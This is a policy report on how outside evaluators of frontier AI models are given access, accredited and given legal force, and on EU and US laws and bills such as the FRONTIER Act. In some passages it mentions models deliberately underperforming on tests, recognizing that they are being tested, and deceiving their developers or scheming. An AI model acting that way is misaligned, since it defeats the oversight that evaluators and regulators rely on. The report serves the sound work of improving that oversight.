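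- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator can query the model and read its outputs but gets little other information. This corresponds to "best practice" and might do for a minor update.
- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about it. This corresponds to "the state of the art" and suits a model with a significant jump in capability.
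- **AL3, or white-box access.** The evaluator can inspect the model fully and train it further. This corresponds to "more innovative" methods and suits a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result.

Deeper access can make a measurement more precise as well as more complete. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of giving the right one-word answer to a question. If an evaluator with black-box access asks 100 times, the estimate of that chance will have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives each word can read the 30 percent directly. Reading probabilities works for short answers but not for an agent's run of several hundred steps, where the evaluator still has to repeat the test.

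Developers have real security reasons to limit access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login credentials. An evaluator may also keep access after its work has finished. Google supported the project and, as a developer, would want these risks taken seriously, but evaluators also took part in the workshops. The paper's remedies include giving evaluators only the access a test needs, for only as long as the test takes, and agreeing on common access tiers so that each contract doesn't have to be written from scratch.

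A developer would have a weaker case for turning down an evaluator on security grounds if an accreditor had already checked the evaluator's security. Neither AI Verify Foundation nor CREST designed its scheme for this purpose, but Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with privileged access to protect that access in proportion to the harm a leak could do.

### How much assurance an audit gives

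Brundage and colleagues' *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a developer. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What could still escape the auditor | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
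| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, test logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

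The first three levels roughly match Charnock and colleagues' access levels, since both move from black-box to white-box access. But an access level describes only what an evaluator was given. An evaluator with full access to a model could spend two days on it and learn very little, so a report should state both levels.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol would fit that level. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research, and they hoped to see them in 2027 at the earliest.

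For capability findings, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor may honestly report no evidence of a dangerous ability that the model has, because a few weeks of testing with an ordinary harness did not bring it out. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Repeating the tests would also produce results from both a developer and an outsider on the same tests, and such pairs are very scarce.

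The independence requirements also become stricter. From AAL-2 upward, accredited organizations do the audits, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay for them. Almost all current evaluations fall below the level where these protections would apply, though a small evaluator with one large client probably needs them just as much.

### Whether accreditation is premature

In 2024 the AI Security Institute said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and it does not appear to have withdrawn that view. Its methods have improved a great deal since, but in 2026 it still could not say whether newer Claude models behaved better or had learned to recognize tests.

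However, AISI objected to certifying models, while accreditation applies to the people who test them. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory runs 40 hacking tasks competently without anyone claiming that a model that fails them is safe. AI Verify Foundation makes the same distinction. It warns that its accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risk, and that the assessment does not cover later changes to the system.

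The British government's doubts apply more directly to accreditation, because an accreditor has little to assess a tester against if there are few technical standards. Brundage and colleagues support accreditation but recognize that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies choose an auditor who will give the opinion they want. New standards can also take years to agree, and AI capabilities can change within months.

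People who want accreditation now reply that firms will keep selling AI audits in the meantime. BSI, which sells certification and so stands to gain, warned of a "wild west" as firms rushed to advertise AI audits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024, though specialist outside assessors were a relatively small part of it. Customers already rely on such firms, and without accreditation they have only the firms' own claims to go on. Brundage and colleagues would start with basic credentials and make the requirements stricter over time, which would also give people a reason to train.

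This is a good argument for accrediting what an assessor can check today, such as record-keeping, security, conflicts of interest and the ability to run a fixed test. It is a much weaker argument for accrediting verdicts on whether a frontier model is dangerous, because no accreditor can yet check those.

Better standards would let accreditors assess more. Singapore has proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. The standard is meant to make test results more reproducible and comparable, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

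AI Verify Foundation could also check whether its five accredited firms agree by asking them all to test the same application before it renews the first accreditations, which expire around October 2027. It would have to set the acceptable spread beforehand. If it calculated z scores from only the five firms' own results, no score could exceed 1.79, and every firm would pass.

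## How accredited test results gain legal force in other fields

Even if all five of Singapore's accredited firms agreed about an AI application, their finding alone would not oblige anyone to act. Other fields have given test results legal force in four ways, often combining them. The four differ in who can challenge a result and on what grounds.

### Four legal routes

A statute can specify who may perform a test. In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 cover any laboratory that does even one test on human material for diagnosis or treatment. The National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* put the number of these laboratories at about 189,000 in 2009. Inspectors visit every two years, and a laboratory that does badly in proficiency tests can lose its certificate, though it can appeal. A person affected by a test result can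 object that the laboratory had no certificate or ignored the required procedure, but whether they can demand a second test depends on the statute.

A law can also create a *presumption of conformity*, which treats a product as meeting a legal requirement if it meets a specified technical standard, unless someone shows otherwise. The EU does this for many kinds of goods. A manufacturer can use a laboratory's report to show that its product meets the standard, and an authority that wants the product off the market then has to make the case against it. The authority might argue that the test was faulty, that the products on sale differ from the sample tested, or that the standard doesn't cover a danger the product poses. EU governments can also object to the standard itself.

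On the third route, a regulator bases its own decision on a laboratory's result, and anyone who objects has to challenge the regulator. An American court will ask whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and had a reasonable basis for its decision. Judges don't repeat the test, and they usually defer to the agency on technical questions. If an agency relied on body A's score of 52 in the earlier example, the developer would probably not win just by producing body B's score of 48. The developer would have a better case if the agency had known about B's score and never explained why it preferred A's.

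Finally, a court can admit a result as evidence. The opposing party can ask the judge to exclude it because the method is unreliable or the laboratory applied it badly. If the judge admits it, that party can still cross-examine the expert and call its own. This route gives people the most direct way to challenge the science behind a test result that goes against them.

### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data in a product. NIST and its Canadian partner have run a validation program for these modules since 1995, and US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated one. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the government treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. If the program revokes a validation, agencies may no longer use the module.

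The vendor picks a laboratory accredited by NVLAP, an accreditation program that NIST also runs. For each requirement, the testing standard gives a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the vendor must supply and the check the tester must perform. Encryption algorithms are especially easy to test because the tester can compare their output with known answers. The laboratory then sends its report to government reviewers, who ask about anything unclear and decide whether to issue a certificate. Accreditation makes the laboratory's report eligible for this review, but the module gets its legal status only from the government's decision.

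NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes how a laboratory gains accreditation. At least two of its testers must pass an exam of about 100 questions. Assessors visit the laboratory and may also give it a sample module to test, then judge the laboratory's competence from its report. An AI scheme could assess laboratories the same way, using a frozen open-weight model as the sample. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped design or build, or in which it has a financial interest.

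The government's review makes it less useful for a vendor to shop for a lenient laboratory, and it also catches gaps in a laboratory's work. Geomys, a company that maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, describes one such gap in *Go FIPS 140-3*. NIST sent back comments on a submission, apparently because the laboratory hadn't asked Geomys for some of the data that might be needed. Geomys couldn't find the relevant test procedures in public and had been relying on the laboratory's guidance.

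Anyone, including a competitor or an academic, can challenge a published validation. The challenger must send the program a signed request that names the certificate and the specific requirement the module fails. The program first asks the laboratory that did the original test for its opinion, which is a weakness because the laboratory is reviewing its own work, but the government makes the decision. It can revoke the validation, add a warning or do nothing, and it can report the laboratory to NVLAP.

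A validation covers particular versions of a module, and any change that the program hasn't reviewed voids it. This rule keeps the certificate accurate but fits poorly with frequent software updates. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2026) that reviewers have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of releases. An AI law with the same rule would need much faster reviews, or developers would have to choose between leaving a model unpatched and losing its validation.

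The test methods also change. The program began validating modules to the current standard in September 2020, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists guidance issued as recently as November 2026. But every laboratory works from the same published standard and guidance, while AI evaluators mostly choose their own harnesses and budgets.

### Forensic science

American forensic scientists have argued for years over whether accrediting a crime laboratory makes its findings fit for court. In 2009, only New York, Oklahoma and Texas required forensic laboratories to meet specific quality standards. Investigators had found serious errors, untrained staff and falsified results at Houston's police laboratory. The National Academies wanted to require accreditation for every forensic laboratory and certification for forensic professionals, and to bar anyone without certification from testifying.

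They also warned that accredited laboratories still make mistakes. By 2005, the main American scheme had accredited 78 percent of publicly funded crime laboratories, so a lack of accreditation could not explain all the doubts about forensic evidence. Some of those doubts concerned the methods themselves.

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, later supported universal accreditation by a vote of 96 percent, but it added in a footnote to *Universal Accreditation* (2015) that judges should not use accreditation as a threshold test for admitting evidence. In response, the Justice Department promised to have its own laboratories accredited within five years and to have its prosecutors use accredited laboratories when practicable. It excluded digital forensics, the branch closest to software testing, and asked for separate recommendations on it.

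In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, distinguished two kinds of validity for forensic methods. A method has *foundational validity* if studies by more than one group show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with error rates low enough for its intended use. It has *validity as applied* if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. A laboratory could keep perfect records of its bite-mark comparisons and follow its written procedure every time, yet still be unable to identify who made the marks. PCAST therefore concluded that neither accreditation nor proficiency testing can substitute for evidence that the method works.

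Many forensic methods rely on an examiner's judgment. In an addendum to its report, PCAST argued that the only way to validate such a method is to give examiners samples with known answers and count how often they are right. This is called a black-box study, because it measures the examiner's accuracy without needing to explain how the examiner reached a conclusion. The results available in 2016 varied greatly between methods:

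| Method | Rate of false matches | PCAST's conclusion in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Chance matches extremely rare; human error more likely | Valid |
| Fingerprints | Could be as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another | Valid, but with a substantial error rate |
| Firearms | About 1 in 66, and could be as high as 1 in 46 | Not yet established, with only one suitable study |
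| Bite marks | Typically above 1 in 10 | Far from valid |

The upper limits from the two fingerprint studies differ 17-fold, and PCAST thought problems with the studies might explain part of the gap. A juror still learns more from either figure than from hearing that fingerprint examiners never make mistakes, as some used to testify.

PCAST could only advise on science. Federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. In *Daubert*, the Court listed several factors for judges to consider, none of them decisive alone:

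- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Accreditation mainly helps to show that a laboratory uses standards. The laboratory's proficiency-test record may also help to show that its staff can apply the method, but the error rate has to come from studies of the method.

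Since December 2023, Rule 702 has stated explicitly that whoever offers an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods. Many courts had been treating weak data or poor application as matters for the jury to weigh, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change. The burden applies to the reliability of the testimony, so a judge can admit an expert's finding without deciding that it is true.

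The committee considered a rule that would have turned PCAST's criteria into law by requiring forensic methods to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate" for their intended use. It rejected the rule because it would have overlapped with Rule 702, nobody had a clear definition of "forensic", and it seemed unfair to single out one kind of expert. In its note, the committee instead advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. The reporter also writes that most courts had stuck to their precedents despite the reports by the National Academies and PCAST. Courts can therefore keep admitting a method long after scientists have questioned it.

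An expert who testified about an AI capability test would face the same rule, and the opposing lawyer could question every choice in the harness and the scoring, including any use of a judge model to mark the agent's work. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a draft note confirming that Rule 702 covers an expert's reliance on AI. An expert who relied solely on a judge model as lenient as the one in Im's study would struggle to defend the score.

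The committee has also proposed Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. The rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output reliably, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional cases. In May 2026 the committee held the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the earliest the rule could take effect is more than three years away.

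### The PIP breast implants

Official approval of a medical device may guarantee little. A company needs a CE mark to sell a device in the EU, and for devices such as breast implants it must first get approval from a *notified body*, an organization designated by an EU state to assess products (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system. PIP still sold implants filled with industrial silicone for years, until the French authorities exposed it in 2010.

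Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and asked the court to hold it liable for any future losses. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland's auditors had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes, they would have seen that PIP wasn't buying approved silicone.

Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices required of a notified body. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) found no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or check the manufacturer's business records. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland's approval therefore meant that an auditor had accepted PIP's quality system, not that anyone had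 tested the silicone in the implants on sale.

The court agreed with Schmitt that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to determine whether a notified body that culpably failed in its duties had to compensate them. National courts disagreed about what those duties were, according to *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017). Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) reports that some recipients had already won cases against TÜV Rheinland. So two patients with identical implants could have different rights against the same auditor, depending on where they sued.

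The EU has since replaced the directive that applied to PIP with a regulation that does require unannounced audits. Lawmakers who give AI evaluators an official role could avoid the same gap by specifying from the start what evaluators must examine. An audit of a developer's safety procedures would not reveal that the developer was serving customers a different model from the one it submitted for testing. To catch that, the law would have to require evaluators to test the public product and allow them to do so without warning.

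Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays if an evaluator misses something. Liability would give evaluators a reason to be thorough, but one large claim could bankrupt a firm with a dozen staff. Evaluators might then avoid the riskiest models unless they could buy insurance or the law capped their liability.

### What AI evaluation would still need

In all three fields, accreditation or its equivalent gives people some reason to trust how a laboratory or auditor works, while a statute, a government agency or a court determines the legal effect of the result. A legislature could give AI evaluators' results legal force at any time, but it could not supply the scientific evidence that the better precedents rest on.

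Cryptographic testers have published requirements and known answers to test against, and fingerprint examiners now have measured error rates. AI evaluators have neither for most of their findings. Interlaboratory comparisons could help estimate an error rate, but they don't reveal mistakes that all the laboratories share.

Measuring an error rate also takes many cases with known answers. If an evaluator gets every one of them right, the highest error rate compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence is roughly:

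**upper limit on error rate ≈ 3 / number of independent cases**

An evaluator needs about 300 cases without a mistake to show that it is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. An organizer could assemble that many transcripts with known verdicts to test reviewers. But nobody has 300 models whose true hacking ability is known, and 300 attempts by one model would count as only one case. So an evaluator could soon tell a judge how often its reviewers misjudge a transcript, but not how often it wrongly concludes that a model is safe.

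Some legal uses need stronger evidence than others. PCAST accepted that detectives may follow leads from exploratory methods, while prosecutors need methods that have been shown to work. A regulator could similarly demand more tests or documents from a developer on the basis of a single capability finding, but require stronger evidence before fining the developer or blocking a release.

The history of DNA evidence suggests that a setback in court can help a field mature. When DNA tests first reached American courts in the late 1980s, people called them infallible, although laboratories had no validated and consistent way to decide whether two samples matched. A New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989, and scientists responded by working together on reliable methods. Those methods later cleared hundreds of wrongly convicted people, many of whom had been convicted partly because of faulty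 forensic testimony.

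## What AI laws and bills say about who may test and whose result counts

The European Union already has a public body with the legal power to test frontier models. In the United States, bills before Congress would license private testers or place government testers inside AI companies, and the states that have acted rely mainly on disclosure. All of these regimes at least partly address who may test and what a finding triggers, but they offer much less guidance on what to do when two findings conflict.

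AI laws and bills also tend to let developers set the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and developers usually set the capability levels in those frameworks themselves. Two testers may therefore disagree about whether a model has reached a level that its own developer chose.

### The EU's own tests

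Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientists who advise the Commission. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. A developer that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems did not change that date.

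The Commission may also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must be independent of AI developers, have up-to-date knowledge of AI, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act doesn't require accreditation or evidence that an expert's results agree with those of other evaluators. It leaves the selection procedure and the conditions of an evaluation to implementing acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under a statute. The Commission could use these rules to require experts to take part in interlaboratory comparisons, without any change to the Act.

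The AI Office can also hire contractors for technical help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Such contractors supply tests and advice, but the Commission keeps the power to demand access.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No score corresponds to "serious and substantiated", so the Commission has to argue in each case that the result justifies the concern.

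### External evaluators and notified bodies

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators of their choosing test them too. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

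To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. The developer first judges whether an evaluator qualifies, though the AI Office supervises how signatories carry out the code. The developer uses the evaluator's finding in its risk assessment and sends any available evaluator reports to the AI Office, but the finding has no automatic legal effect.

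Under Article 55, developers may rely on the code to help demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Only such a standard, not the code, can create a presumption of conformity.

Notified bodies have a firmer legal position, but they assess some high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. These include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval. A national authority designates each body after checking its independence, competence and insurance, and an accreditation certificate can serve as evidence. For these systems, the Act also makes evaluator shopping harder and settles whose result counts, two problems it leaves open for general-purpose models. A company applying to one notified body must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must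 run adequate tests of its own, and the certificate then depends on its conclusion, subject to appeal.

A similar rule for frontier models would be easy to write, but it would work less well because frontier evaluators usually can't test against a shared harmonised standard the way notified bodies can.

### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that is not yet law, sets out the roles of outside reviewers at length. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day.

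The July text provides for two kinds of outside reviewer, both hired by the developer:

| | Compliance auditor | Independent verification organization (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
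| License | None | From a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Question to answer | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted version | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor's task is to check whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, so an auditor could do this well without testing a model.

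The IVO has the broader task of judging whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

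Two IVOs could therefore agree on every capability score and still reach opposite conclusions. One might accept the risk from a model's dangerous hacking ability because its safeguards are strong and its benefits large, while the other might value the benefits less and reject the risk. An interlaboratory comparison of scores would not detect this disagreement. To detect it, the organizer would have to give several IVOs the same evidence and compare their conclusions.

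The bill also addresses the liability question raised by the PIP breast implant cases, and it strongly favors the tester. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over harm from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity would make it possible for small evaluators to take on the riskiest models, but their main reason to be careful would then be the threat of losing their license.

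### What an applicant has to show to get a license

Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
- how it would recommend corrective action and check that the developer took it
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of its staff and theirs

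The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The second finding would be hard to make. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An Under Secretary who applied the wording literally might never license anyone, while a looser reading would mean judging the plan only on paper.

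The licensing criteria cover test methods, but each applicant proposes its own. They don't mention accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 or any other standard. They also don't require a proficiency test, a statement of uncertainty, a decision rule, or any check that two applicants would get the same result from the same model. Two licensed IVOs could lawfully use different harnesses, token budgets and marking rules.

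The Under Secretary could fill much of this gap by regulation. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments and allows any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. Either provision could probably support a rule requiring IVOs to be accredited for their fixed tests and to take part in a yearly comparison. But Congress would not have required this rule, and a later Under Secretary could repeal it.

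The grounds for revoking a license are more demanding than the grounds for granting one. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable mitigation, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. It would also lose its license if its methods became obsolete, but not for wrongly finding a model dangerous. The licensing rules therefore push IVOs toward caution, while the developers who hire them have a commercial reason to prefer lenient ones. It is not possible to know in advance which pressure would be stronger.

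The bill limits evaluator shopping only in part. A developer can't suppress an IVO's assessment report, because the Under Secretary receives it at the same time as the developer. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment it conducted under its framework. But the bill doesn't prevent a developer from sounding out several IVOs before hiring one, or from replacing an IVO whose reports it dislikes.

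Section 7 would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Adding how often their findings agree would take little extra work.

### From a finding to an emergency order

After an ordinary assessment report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. A developer that fails to respond, or withholds access, can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Refusing to carry out a recommendation isn't clearly among the penalized violations, so developers would have to follow an IVO's recommendations only if the Under Secretary's rules required it.

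If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider issuing an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, but doesn't have to issue one. The Secretary can also issue an order without a referral.

An emergency order comes in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

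There is little time to dispute a test result. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40. The Secretary then has five days to issue a final order, because the provisional order lapses on day 45 and a final order is possible only while the provisional one is in force. Thirty days would be enough to rerun automated tests and compare transcripts, but it would be difficult to also fit in weeks of expert probing.

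At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with appeals going to the D.C. Circuit. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. In the meantime, the order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and violating it could cost up to $10 million a day.

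Some alarming test results would not count as incidents that a developer has to report separately. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill makes a model's deception of its own developer a reportable incident, which an earlier draft of the wider legislative package did not. But the bill excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is sensible, since otherwise every test that found scheming would set off a 72-hour deadline. The government would therefore learn of such findings mainly through the developer's own risk reports or its IVO.

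### The bills in December 2026

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two competing bills had appeared. None of the three is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article comparing them in the newsletter Transformer.

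| Bill | Who tests | What the government could do | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed IVOs | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocked on audits, transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release | Survive |
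| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Survive |

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would attach the most immediate consequence to a test. A developer that couldn't show an acceptable result would not get approval and could not sell its product. A disagreement between two IVOs could therefore decide whether the product can be sold, which would give the developer a strong reason to look for the more favorable IVO.

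The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators, rather than private ones, test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. Sponsors from both parties released an outline on November 19. Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, said in the announcement that they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A government evaluator has no client to please, and having only one testing body avoids conflicting results between bodies. But nobody else's result would routinely check the official one, so a fault like the one in Singapore's parser could go unnoticed and affect a decision to block or clear a model. Congress could guard against this by having the official evaluators take part in comparisons with outside laboratories.

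Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. The July FRONTIER Act would not be much quicker. It would require the largest developers to hire an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. If that license came on the day the licensing rules were due, the requirement would begin about a year and a half after enactment.

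The White House's SI Force set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Auditors may therefore be working well before Congress decides what qualifications they need.

### State laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law gives outside testers no authority and sets no qualifications for them, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

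*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The main aim of this approach is to produce evidence for later policy. Conflicting test results serve that aim because they show legislators how uncertain the measurements are. The paper also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

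SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer with a threshold of 50 published one evaluator's score of 48 but not another's score of 52. The state's attorney general might argue that this was misleading. The developer could answer that it had honestly judged the first test to be better, and the law protects a developer's statements if they are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A court would then have to examine why the two scores differed, a question California law does not otherwise address.

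New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 build on California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Connecticut chose a voluntary pilot of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and Virginia chose a study, so neither state gives a tester's finding any force against a developer that doesn't take part.

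The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including outside audits or tests. In a June report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, objected to the same feature in the wider package because he thought its safety rules were too weak to justify overriding the states. One argument for a single national rule on testers is that separate lists of approved evaluators in fifty states would produce more conflicting findings. That argument is weaker when the national rule doesn't require the approved evaluators to agree.

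### A conflict under the EU rules

Suppose a developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and the developer's framework treats a score of 50 on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous. The external evaluator it hired gives the model 10 million tokens per attempt and gets 44. The AI Office then runs the same tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt and gets 57.

The AI Office was entitled to run its test. An evaluator's favorable report doesn't prevent the Office from investigating a systemic risk, and the developer had to provide access. The Office's result, unlike the evaluator's, can also support a request for mitigation under Article 93, because only an evaluation under Article 92 can do so.

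Most of the 13-point gap probably comes from the token budget. In AISI's example, each doubling of the budget added about 5.4 points, so going from 10 million to 50 million tokens, or 2.3 doublings, would add about 12.5. The code gives the Office some guidance, because it calls for tests that avoid under-elicitation and match what a realistic attacker could do, and a determined attacker could afford 50 million tokens. It also calls for developers to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation when they define their risk levels. A developer that treated a score of 44 on the smaller budget as comfortably safe would have trouble explaining its margin.

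None of this makes 57 the official score, because the code doesn't specify a token budget and neither the code nor the Act has a rule for choosing between two results. The Commission would still have to explain why 57 on these tasks amounts to a serious and substantiated concern. The developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposed a measure, and could submit the evaluator's report. The developer could also offer commitments, such as tighter safeguards, which the Commission can make binding. Many disputes would probably end with such commitments, without anyone deciding which score was right.

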